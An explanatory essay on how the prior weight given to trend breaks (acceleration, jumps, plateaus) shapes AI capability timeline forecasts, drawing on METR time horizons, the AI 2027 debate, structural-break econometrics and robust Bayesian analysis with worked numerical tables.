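# How the prior placed on discontinuity hypotheses drives conclusions in AI forecasting

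## What counts as a break, and how a forecast gives it weight

AI forecasters try to estimate when AI systems will reach stated levels of ability, and how quickly they will improve after that. Most quantitative forecasts take a measure of ability that has risen fairly steadily for several years and extend the trend to a level that matters. This works only if the trend continues, so every such forecast includes a judgement, often unstated, about how likely progress is to depart sharply from its past course. Such a departure is called a break, and its prior weight is the probability a forecaster gives it before considering the available data. When the data can't settle whether a break will occur, the prior weight directly affects the forecast date.

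An exchange in 2025 shows how this happens. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the AI safety organisation ARC, disagreed with a co-author of the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Both were looking at data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. That length had doubled at regular intervals for years, and somewhat faster in the latest year. Hilton thought it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to these data, meaning a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. He argued that the recent speed-up came from developers beginning to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from a low base, and that they could not keep increasing it at that pace.

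The forecaster mostly agreed about the data but had still given the two curves equal weight "for conceptual reasons". He argued that going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks seems to require new skills in planning and error correction, whereas an agent that can work productively for a million years needs hardly anything new to work for ten million. Hilton disagreed, because a ten-million-year project could well be harder than ten separate projects of a million years each, since somebody has to fit the parts together.

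Choosing a superexponential curve over an exponential one can move a forecast by years. With its parameters at their medians, one version of the AI 2027 model reaches a "superhuman coder" in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The gap is wider in the successor model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). That model forecasts an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. With the parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, the date was 2029. Switching to a pure exponential, with his other parameters fixed, moved it to 2034.

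### Updating a weight

Bayes' rule describes how a weight should change when data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. Dividing the likelihood under one hypothesis by the likelihood under another gives the Bayes factor, and the rule is then a multiplication:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The posterior is the probability after the update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next AI model's result had a 60% chance of landing above a certain mark on the accelerating curve and a 30% chance on the exponential. If it lands above the mark, the Bayes factor is 2. A forecaster who gave the accelerating curve 50% had odds of 1 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 67%. A forecaster who gave it 5% had odds of 1 to 19, which become 2 to 19, or just under 10%. Both updated correctly on the same result, but the gap between them grew from 45 to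 about 57 percentage points.

| Prior weight on acceleration | Posterior, Bayes factor 1 | Posterior, Bayes factor 2 | Posterior, Bayes factor 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second forecaster would need a Bayes factor of 19 to reach the first forecaster's prior, which would take about five independent results as strong as the one above. The data in the 2025 exchange were much weaker. The AI 2027 author thought they barely distinguished the two hypotheses, and the reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four curve shapes that fit equally well. When the Bayes factor is near 1, the posterior stays close to the prior.

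### Kinds of break

A one-off jump, which many writers call a discontinuity, raises a measure well above its trend in a single step. Growth may then continue at the old rate, in which case a jump worth six months of ordinary progress brings every later milestone forward by six months.

A change of slope affects a forecast more the further ahead it looks. The post *METR Time Horizons* compares METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, with a newer one of about three and a half. A milestone six doublings away is 42 months off at the first rate and 21 at the second. Kokotajlo, like Hilton, attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning and expected it to slow. It had not slowed by November 2026, when task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime,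 so the comparison is loose, but on its face it suggests a lasting new slope more than a temporary speed-up or a curve that is still steepening.

Superexponential growth departs from the exponential default without a break at any single moment. Forecasters often describe it with a doubling difficulty factor, *d*, which is the ratio of the effort needed for one doubling to the effort needed for the previous one. If effort flows in at a constant rate and the first doubling takes *T* months, the next takes *dT*, then *d*²*T*, and when *d* is below 1 the infinite series sums to *T*/(1 − *d*). With *T* at 4 months and *d* at 0.9, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months, a finite-time singularity. The AI Futures Project interprets an infinite value as AI that outperforms humans on tasks of any length. The first three doublings take 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months, which is hard to distinguish from an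 ordinary exponential when measurements are noisy.

Progress can also slow. If *d* is above 1, each doubling is harder than the last. Growth in inputs may slow too, since chip production, investment and energy cannot grow at their recent rates forever. If progress nearly stops, the break is a plateau.

The remaining kind of break comes from AI research itself. Once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, progress and research speed each other up. This may lead to a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research on itself to far exceeding human ability. The feedback can bend a trend upwards even when *d* equals 1, so the AI Futures Project models it separately from *d*. A low weight on one of these kinds of acceleration implies very little about the other. Hilton, for example, puts 5% or less on a superexponential fit to past data but considers a superexponential trend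 "fairly likely eventually" because of feedback from automated research.

### What the measures measure

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at the centre of the 2025 exchange. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time skilled humans need for it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR runs each AI model on a set of tasks with known or estimated human times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), slightly rearranged, the probability of success on a task of human length *t* is

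p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Models usually finish tasks at a five-hour horizon much faster than people do, so the figure does not mean that the AI works unattended for five hours. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The same note gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Individual tasks strongly affect estimates at the top of the range. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over 7, largely because of a handful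 of machine-learning problems on which it did very well. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since published an update with much longer tasks in the set, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

These errors affect some uses of the measure more than others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The average slope of the trend is therefore fairly reliable, while a jump of less than about twofold between two models may be noise. The measure is least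 reliable for changes in the slope, because most of the longest tasks in METR's earlier set had estimated human times rather than measured ones. If those estimates err in one direction, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids human times altogether. Epoch AI, a research group, builds it from scores on 41 benchmarks, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. Each AI model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, such that

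expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI estimates all of these together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so no assumed trend over time can create or smooth away a bend in the index. But a point on the scale means little by itself. A single scale also works poorly for tasks that are trivial for humans and hard for AI, and *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds dimensions to try to fix this.

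Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, effective compute triples for the same amount of training compute. This definition requires some measure of ability, as the AI Futures Project concedes in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In its current model, the project uses ECI and assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points. A trend can then be straight when plotted against effective compute and still bend when plotted against time, because growth in effective compute has sped up or slowed down.

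### A jump on one measure, a smooth line on another

Epoch AI gives an example of two benchmarks with equal difficulty but different slopes. When a model goes from 145 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so someone who follows only ARC-AGI sees a leap.

Time horizons can exaggerate in the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

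A possible break appeared in mathematics in 2026. Hilton quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who had watched AI progress from problems that take a mathematician about a minute, to competition problems that take ten minutes, to International Mathematical Olympiad problems that take a hundred. The time seemed to grow tenfold each year, and on that trend Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in perhaps 2028. AI solved one much sooner. Measured by how long the problems take people, this looks like a sharp upward break, but Epoch's version of the index for mathematics had not accelerated over the same period.

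People who replied to Hilton proposed several ways to reconcile the two. One suggested that ability had grown steadily but that human time is an erratic measure of it, because it depends on what people happen to find hard. Another disputed the old trend, arguing that at a constant accuracy of about 83%, AI had covered the last two of Brown's steps in ten months instead of two years, so progress had been faster all along than he thought. If that is right, part of the apparent break comes from underestimating past progress. Hilton wanted a careful count before drawing conclusions, and would treat a confirmed break as substantial evidence against his earlier argument for exponential growth.

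### Where forecasters put the weight

A forecast gives weight to a break most visibly by assigning an explicit probability to a scenario that contains one. The AI 2027 forecasters ran an exponential and a superexponential version of their model and averaged the results according to the weight on each, producing a mixture forecast. Readers who disagree with the weights can find and change them.

A prior on a curvature parameter is harder to spot. The AI Futures Model has a probability distribution over *d*, and the share below 1 is in effect the weight on acceleration, while the share above 1 is the weight on a slowdown. Small differences in *d* compound. At a *d* of 0.92, a doubling twenty steps from now needs less than a fifth of the effort a doubling needs today. With the model's default settings, according to the post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, raising *d*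 from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

Forecasters can also choose a model in which the break cannot happen. Thomas Kwa did this openly in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa objected that changing *d* alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and doubted that anyone could pin down *d* from a measure as loosely defined as time horizon. His model leaves out *d* and assumes no superexponential growth, a deliberately conservative choice. Kwa then concludes that every sensible model should have superhuman AI researchers arriving before 2036, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down and progress does not plateau. The calculation therefore leaves out the chance of a plateau, and anyone who repeats the date without that condition gives a plateau no weight.

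The choice of curve has the same effect even when the forecaster only means to describe the data. METR fits an exponential to its time horizons because, up to March 2025, it matched them much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and nothing in the data pointed to the slowdown that an S-shaped curve needs. Those are good reasons to summarise the past that way, but extending the exponential into the future without adjustment rules out both acceleration and a plateau. Tests for breaks also depend on such choices. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for a single date at which progress sped up, and acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

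Evidence can raise a small weight but not a weight of zero, because any Bayes factor multiplied by zero is still zero, as the last row of the table shows. For this reason the statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving zero probability to anything logically possible, a maxim he called Cromwell's rule. New data can still change the model's existing parameters. If growth is accelerating, a forecaster who keeps refitting an exponential will find a shorter doubling time each time, but the predicted dates will still be too late. Hilton recommends something close to this, an exponential weighted towards recent data with wide error bars on its slope, and expects it to beat a superexponential fit because there are too few data points to estimate curvature. That may well be the better choice over a year or two. If it turns out to be wrong, updating the exponential model won't reveal the curvature,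 and the forecaster has to notice the pattern of misses and replace the model.

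## How the weight on a break changes a forecast

Suppose a forecaster has two scenarios for the date when AI reaches some milestone. In one the past trend continues, and in the other a break brings the milestone forward. Write F₀(t) for the probability of reaching it by date *t* if the trend continues, F₁(t) for the same probability if the break occurs, and *w* for the weight on the break. The mixture forecast is

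F(t) = (1 − w)F₀(t) + wF₁(t)

For a fixed date, F₀(t) and F₁(t) are constants, so the probability of arrival by that date changes linearly with *w*. Every extra ten percentage points of weight adds a tenth of the gap between F₀(t) and F₁(t). The median, the date at which F(t) reaches 50%, changes much less evenly.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. In the smooth scenario, the arrival date has a normal distribution with a mean of 2036 and a standard deviation of 3 years. In the break scenario, the mean is 2029 and the standard deviation is 1.5 years. The chance of arrival by 2030 is therefore about 2% without the break and about 75% with it. In the table, the 10th percentile is the date by which the forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival.

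| Weight on the break | Chance of arrival by 2030 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2032.2 | 2036.0 | 2039.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 2030.1 | 2035.6 | 2039.7 |
| 40% | 31% | 2028.0 | 2033.1 | 2038.9 |
| 50% | 39% | 2027.7 | 2031.3 | 2038.5 |
| 60% | 46% | 2027.5 | 2030.3 | 2038.0 |

The chance of arrival by 2030 rises by about 7 percentage points for every 10 points of weight added to a break, whatever the starting weight. Raising the weight from 10% to 20% brings the median arrival date forward by half a year, while a rise from 40% to 50% brings it forward by 1.8 years.

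The reason is that extra weight on the break puts more than half of the probability before the old median, and the median must then move earlier until the two halves balance again. How far it has to move depends on how much probability each year holds. If *m* is the median and f(m) the density of the mixture at that date, the rate of change is

dm/dw = −(F₁(m) − F₀(m)) / f(m)

At a weight of 10%, the median is near the centre of the smooth scenario, where a single year has about 12% of the probability. At 45%, it is in early 2032, which is late for the break scenario and early for the smooth one, and a single year there has only 4.5%. With so little probability in these years, the median moves through them quickly as the weight changes. A median in 2032 also describes the forecaster's expectations poorly, since neither scenario makes that year likely.

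A small weight mostly affects the early tail. Raising *w* from 0 to 10% moves the median five months earlier, but it moves the 10th percentile two years earlier and makes arrival by 2030 four times as likely. Two forecasters could report almost the same median and still give very different advice to someone preparing for an early arrival. The weight hardly matters for late dates. The probability of arrival by 2040 is above 90% in both scenarios, and raising *w* from 0 to 10% increases it by less than one percentage point.

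Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about AI timelines, makes a similar criticism of medians. Its example is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028 and has its median in 2030, but its 80% interval runs from 2027 to sometime after 2050. Reducing this to "4 years" would leave out a 10% chance that such AI arrives within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years.

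Downward breaks mainly affect the later dates in a forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the alternative to the smooth scenario is a plateau on which AI never reaches the milestone. A 20% weight on the plateau moves the median from 2036 to 2037, and a 40% weight moves it to late 2038. At 50% there is no median, because the probability of arrival never exceeds one half. The 90th percentile disappears at a weight of only 10%. The chance of arrival by 2030 was just 2% without the plateau, so it can fall very little. A forecaster who reports only early dates can therefore leave out the plateau with little visible error, but one who also reports late dates will get those badly wrong.

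### Mixing probabilities or averaging dates

Some forecasters combine scenarios by averaging the dates. With a 40% weight on the break, the average in the example is 0.6 × 2036 + 0.4 × 2029, or 2033.2. This is close to the mixture's median, but the two methods' results differ in nearly every other respect.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of combining epidemic forecasts, the mixture and the Vincent average. The mixture, also called a linear opinion pool, averages the probabilities that the forecasts give to each date. The Vincent average takes the date that each forecast assigns to a given percentile and averages those dates. The Vincent average of two normal forecasts is a normal distribution halfway between them, or nearer to the one with more weight, whereas a mixture keeps both peaks if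 the forecasts are far enough apart.

In the invented example, the Vincent average has a standard deviation of 2.4 years and gives a 9% chance of arrival by 2030. The mixture of the same two scenarios, with the same weights, gives a 31% chance. Howerton and colleagues give the mixture's variance as the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance between their means. In this example the two terms are 6.3 and 11.8, so about two thirds of the variance comes from not knowing whether the break will occur, and the Vincent average leaves that part out.

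The right method depends on why the forecasts differ. Howerton and colleagues recommend the Vincent average when each forecast is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, and the mixture when each describes a different possible future. A break and its absence are different futures, so the mixture is the better choice. A known objection is that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts will itself be too wide unless they are identical. That is a good reason for caution when pooling experts who have each already allowed for the chance of a break. The objection is weaker for mixing scenarios, because neither F₀ nor F₁ accounts for that chance until they are weighted by *w*.

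### When the data barely move the weight

The rule that posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds can be written for the weight itself. If *B* is the Bayes factor in favour of the break, the new weight is

w′ = Bw / (1 − w + Bw)

When *B* is 1, *w*′ equals *w* and the forecast stays where it was.

A Bayes factor slightly above 1 raises the weight on a break only a little, and the effect on the median depends on the starting weight. With *B* at 1.2, a 40% weight becomes 44%, and the median in the example moves forward by nearly ten months. A 10% weight becomes 12%, and the median moves by about one month. Someone who looks only at medians might conclude that the forecaster who started at 10% ignored the evidence.

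A real example is the choice between six and seven breaks in US interest rates. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004 working paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2006) fitted models with different numbers of breaks to fifty years of monthly Treasury bill rates. The log of the likelihood, averaged over each model's parameters, was −310.87 for six breaks and −312.37 for seven, a difference that corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 4.5. Because the models had equal prior weight, the posterior probabilities were 82% for six breaks and 18% for seven. A prior that favoured seven breaks by 4.5 to 1 would have made the two equally probable.

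In that case the choice made almost no difference to the forecasts, because the two models predicted nearly the same rates. A disputed weight affects a forecast only in proportion to the gap between the scenarios, F₁(t) − F₀(t). It can matter a lot in AI forecasting, when an exponential and an accelerating curve nearly match over the past but then predict dates years apart. Robust Bayesian analysis handles such cases by running the forecast with a set of priors instead of one.

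Stronger evidence eventually arrives. In the invented example, the probability that AI has not reached the milestone by 2030 is 25% with the break and 98% without it. Observing that outcome therefore gives a Bayes factor of about 0.26, which lowers a 40% weight on the break to 15%. By then, it is too late to use the forecast to prepare for an arrival before 2030.

### Breaks that can happen in any year

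A single weight suits a break that happens once or never. New training methods, supply shocks and research breakthroughs can come in any year, and more than once. If each year has an independent chance *h* of a break, the chance of at least one break in *n* years is

1 − (1 − h)^n

Over five years this gives about 10% if *h* is 2% and 41% if *h* is 10%. Over ten years the figures are 18% and 65%. A weight on "a break" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster states the period. The five-year figures are close to two of the weights in the table above, which gave medians of 2035.6 and 2033.1. Assuming a break every ten years on average instead of every fifty could therefore move the median two and a half years earlier. At 10% a year there is also an 8% chance of two or more breaks within five years, which a mixture of one smooth scenario and one break scenario leaves out.

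Nobody knows *h*, and averaging the forecast over its possible values gives a different answer from using their average. Suppose a forecaster thinks 2% and 10% a year are equally likely. The chance of a break within twenty years is then 61%, whereas using the average of 6% would give 71%. Each year without a break is weak evidence for the lower rate. Ten such years would raise the forecaster's probability for the 2% rate from 50% to 70%.

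Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* applies the same arithmetic to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Davidson treats each calendar year as a trial that could produce AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success.

The yearly chance of a break may not be constant. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), argued that the yearly probability of AGI will drop sharply after 2030, because developers cannot keep quadrupling training compute every year and will also run out of easy improvements to algorithms. When the rate varies, the forecaster multiplies together each year's chance of no break and subtracts the result from 1. A rate of 10% for five years followed by 2% for five gives a 47% chance over the decade, almost the same as a steady 6%. But the chance of a break in the first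 five years is 41% with the falling rate and only 27% with the steady one.

### Learning about future breaks from past ones

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann forecast series in which new breaks might occur before the target date. They divide the past into regimes, the stretches between one break and the next. For Treasury bills, they use an equation that predicts each month's rate from the previous month's, and its constant, persistence and amount of noise can differ between regimes.

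The economists' main assumption is that the parameters of every regime, past or future, come from one common distribution, which they call a meta distribution. Six breaks make seven regimes, so they estimate the meta distribution from seven draws. They use the lengths of the regimes to estimate how likely the current one is to end in any month. If no break comes, the current parameters continue to apply. If one does, they draw new parameters from the meta distribution. The final forecast averages over all these cases, weighted by their probabilities, and the weight on a break grows with the distance to the target date.

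Pesaran and colleagues tested this on 1998 to 2002, using only data up to the end of 1997. The mixture's typical error (root mean square) was 1.37 percentage points, against 1.58 for a version that allowed no new breaks. Interest rates fell steeply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002 the actual rate was outside the no-break forecast's central 90% range two thirds of the time, and never outside the mixture's. This is encouraging, but every forecast started from the same month, so the result comes from a single episode with about one break.

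AI forecasters have far less data to learn from. A common way to estimate *h* is to treat the prior as an imagined record of earlier years and add the real record to it. If the prior equals one break in 50 years, and six real years contain one break, the combined record has two breaks in 56 years, or 3.6% a year. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, gives the resulting chance of at least one break in the next five years, allowing for the remaining uncertainty about *h*.

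| Prior, as an imagined record | Before any data | After six years with no break | After six years with one break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 break in 50 years | 9% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 break in 10 years | 36% | 25% | 45% |
| Half a break in 1 year | 75% | 25% | 61% |

The bottom row uses the prior that Pesaran and colleagues chose as uninformative for dating past breaks, with years in place of months. Their fifty years of monthly data outweighed it, and their estimates hardly changed when they tried alternatives. Six yearly observations are too few to do the same, so with one break in the record, the five-year chance ranges from 16% to 61%, depending on the prior.

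The table also assumes that forecasters agree on how many breaks there have been. Epoch AI's test on its capability index places one in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling that Epoch AI set as its threshold for an acceleration. A forecaster using the middle row would say 45% if they counted this as a break and 25% if they didn't.

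*TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research, has a similar borderline case. Its test for a change in trend finds a break in one measure, the compute multiplier, on 11 December 2025. On a second measure, the performance multiplier, the strongest sign of a break falls on the same date but is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so *TasteVal* fits a single trend to that measure. Extending that trend would give the break no weight, as with METR's exponential, though a p-value of 0.12 is hardly evidence that no break happened. The test also needs at least three AI models on each side of a break, so it cannot detect one that began with the latest two.

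The likely size of a future break is even harder to learn than its frequency. The estimate depends on the number of regimes, however many models or months each contains, and one break gives only two. If the two slopes in Epoch AI's index are draws from a normal distribution, the usual 95% interval for that distribution's standard deviation runs from about 0.1 to 7.6, and the upper end is eleven times the current slope. In practice, the limit on how large a break can plausibly be has to come from the prior. Even with seven regimes, Pesaran and colleagues found that one setting of this part of the prior had to be chosen carefully, because low values forced all the regimes to look alike.

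The average of Epoch AI's two slopes is 0.52, below the current 0.689, so a meta distribution centred on that average would make the next break more likely to slow progress than to speed it up. Forecasters may have good reasons to expect breaks to bring acceleration, such as feedback from automated research, but they can't get that expectation from this method, because it treats the regimes as interchangeable draws and would not account for a tendency for each to be faster than the last.

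A prior that looks neutral can still change a forecast. *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-point Models* (Koop and Potter, 2004) examines a prior that spreads each break evenly over the remaining dates. If that prior also requires exactly two breaks within the data, it concentrates the second break's probability near the end of the sample, where the forecast begins. The paper compares it with a prior that lets some breaks fall after the data end. The comparison uses about sixty years of quarterly US growth figures, a much longer series than those for AI capabilities. The standard deviation of the next quarter's forecast was 0.62 with the first prior and 0.49 with the second.

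Koop and Potter also point out that the data contain no direct information about a break after the sample ends, so the posterior for such a break is normally the same as the prior. The meta distribution avoids this problem only by assuming that future breaks resemble past ones. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead assumes that progress will plateau unless there is a significant breakthrough, and acknowledges that the forecast then depends on whether to expect another one as large as reasoning models. Its projected plateau amounts to setting the chance of such a breakthrough at zero. If the chance were 10% a year, there would be a 41% chance of one within five years. The fitted curve gives no reason to prefer one of these rates to the other, so a forecaster has to look for evidence outside the series, for instance in how often progress in other technologies has jumped.

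## Robust Bayesian analysis: testing a forecast against many priors

When the data do not determine how much weight to give a discontinuity, a forecaster can still measure how much the forecast depends on that weight. The forecaster replaces the single prior with a class of priors that reasonable people might hold, and reports the lowest and highest answers they produce. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis, which James Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

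I. J. Good argued early on that vague prior information should be represented by a set of distributions instead of one. Sivaganesan recounts in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (1993) that Peter Huber calculated the range of posterior probabilities for one such set in 1973, and that Berger laid out the general case in 1984. Lavine quotes Berger's standard in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987), which is that a good answer should stay about the same for "any reasonable sampling model and prior distribution".

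The sampling model in an AI forecast includes the shape of the curve. In *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, Pericchi (1998) would use classes only for the prior and handle doubts about the model through model selection, but he adds that priors always have a pronounced effect when the competing models differ in complexity. An accelerating curve has one more parameter than an exponential, and both fit METR's data about equally well. Model selection therefore can't choose between them, and the class of priors has to cover both.

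An example from Berger's 1985 textbook, reproduced in Ruggeri's *Bayesian Robustness* (2018), shows why one prior may not be enough. An expert thinks that a quantity is equally likely to be above or below 0, has a 50% chance of being between −1 and 1, and has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Both a normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, fit this description. If a measurement with a standard error of 1 gives a value of 1, the posterior mean is 0.69 under the normal prior and 0.52 under the Cauchy prior. If the value is 10, the posterior means are 6.87 and 9.80. The expert never described the tails, which matter most when the data are surprising, as they would be after a discontinuity.

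### Epsilon-contamination

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, start from the prior that someone has stated, p₀, and allow for some error in it:

p = (1 − ε)p₀ + εq

With an ε of 0.1, the forecaster gives the stated prior 90% of the weight and leaves the distribution for the other 10% open. The formula has the same form as a mixture forecast, but in a mixture the forecaster specifies the break scenario. Here q can be any distribution in a chosen set, and the forecaster searches for the one that changes the answer most.

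Suppose p₀ gives an event A, such as the arrival of some AI milestone by 2030, a 10% chance. Before any data arrive, q could give A any probability from 0 to 1. The chance of A is then at least 0.9 × 10% = 9% and at most 9% + 10% = 19%.

Data complicate this, because they may fit q better than p₀. Let *B* be the Bayes factor in favour of q. The share of probability on q updates in the same way as the weight on a break, to ε′ = εB / (1 − ε + εB), and the posterior probability of A is

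P(A) = (1 − ε′)P₀(A) + ε′Q(A)

where P₀(A) and Q(A) are the probabilities of A after the data under the base prior and under q. To make P(A) as high as possible, q should make A certain and also fit the data as well as it can. It achieves both by putting all its probability on one hypothesis, the best-fitting of those under which A happens. Spreading q over other such hypotheses would only worsen its fit, and moving part of it to hypotheses under which A doesn't happen would add support to the other side. If this best hypothesis makes the data *r* times as probable as the base model does, the upper bound is

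[(1 − ε)P₀(A) + εr] / (1 − ε + εr)

For the lower bound, q goes entirely on the best-fitting hypothesis under which A does not happen. With *r* now measuring the fit of that hypothesis, the bound is

(1 − ε)P₀(A) / (1 − ε + εr)

Suppose the base probability after the data is still 10% and ε is 0.1. If the best alternative on each side fits the data as well as the base model, *r* is 1 and the range is again 9% to 19%. If each fits five times better, ε′ rises to 36% and the range becomes about 6% to 42%. The next table gives the range for other values.

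| ε | Best alternatives fit equally well | 5 times better | 20 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9% to 10.9% | 9.5% to 14.3% | 8.3% to 25.1% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% to 14.5% | 7.9% to 28.8% | 4.9% to 56.2% |
| 0.1 | 9.0% to 19.0% | 6.4% to 42.1% | 3.1% to 72.1% |
| 0.2 | 8.0% to 28.0% | 4.4% to 60.0% | 1.7% to 85.0% |

The ranges extend much further up than down because a 10% probability has more room to rise than to fall. For a base probability of 90%, they would be the mirror image.

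### Why arbitrary alternatives are too generous

If q can be any distribution, it can put all its probability on an absurd curve. Suppose that 20 measurements of AI ability each miss the base curve by one standard error. If the errors are normal, a curve drawn through every point makes the data e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the base curve does. After the last measurement, this curve can take whatever path makes A most or least probable, such as rising to infinity next month or staying flat forever. With an ε of 0.1, the range for A then runs from less than 0.01% to more than 99.9%. Ruggeri lists the class with arbitrary q among the "useless" ones that are popular because their ranges are easy to compute.

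Restricting q can greatly narrow the range of posterior probabilities. Sivaganesan gives the example of a child who scores 115 on an intelligence test with a standard error of 10, in a population with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The base prior gives an 89% chance that the child's true score is above 100. With an ε of 0.1 and arbitrary q, the formulas above give a range of 82% to 92%. When Sivaganesan requires every prior in the class to have a single peak at 100 and a median of 100, the range narrows to 89% to 91%.

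How much a restriction helps depends on how well the data agree with the base prior. In an example that Ruggeri takes from Shyamalkumar, the base prior for a quantity is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the measurement error is normal with standard deviation 1, and ε is 0.1. The table gives the posterior mean.

| Measurement | Base prior alone | Range, arbitrary q | Range, symmetric q with one peak at 0 |
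|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.45 | 0.97 to 1.12 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.85 to 4.48 | 1.96 to 3.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 2.61 to 8.48 | 2.87 to 5.87 |

At a measurement of 6, which the base prior makes very unlikely, even the restricted class leaves a wide range. The assumption about measurement error matters just as much. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, so that large errors are fairly common, the restricted range at 6 becomes 0.33 to 2.88, which barely overlaps the range in the table. An AI forecaster faces a similar choice when a new model's time horizon is far above the trend, since the result could reflect real progress or a few unusual tasks.

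Requiring a single peak makes sense for an intelligence score, but it is a poor restriction when forecasters disagree about whether a break will occur. A forecaster who expects progress either to continue smoothly or to break sharply has a prior with two peaks. A class of single-peaked priors would exclude that prior, and the resulting narrow range of conclusions would make the forecast look more robust than it is.

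A quantile class avoids this. The forecaster gives the probability that the doubling difficulty factor *d* is below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1, or above 1, but doesn't specify the distribution within each interval. These probabilities are fairly easy to obtain, though Pericchi warns that the class still admits very wild priors. Ruggeri reports an example from Berger and O'Hagan in which the base prior gives one interval a posterior probability of 39%. Fixing only the prior probabilities of the intervals lets that posterior probability range from 21% to 60%. Also requiring the prior to have a single peak narrows the range to 32% to 45%.

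An AI forecaster can also limit *q* to a list of scenarios written down before looking at the latest results. The list might contain an accelerating curve with *d* between 0.8 and 1, a plateau that starts within ten years, and a jump worth up to two years of progress. Curves with so few free parameters can't pass through every data point, so *r* stays moderate. Each end of the range also corresponds to a scenario that people can argue about.

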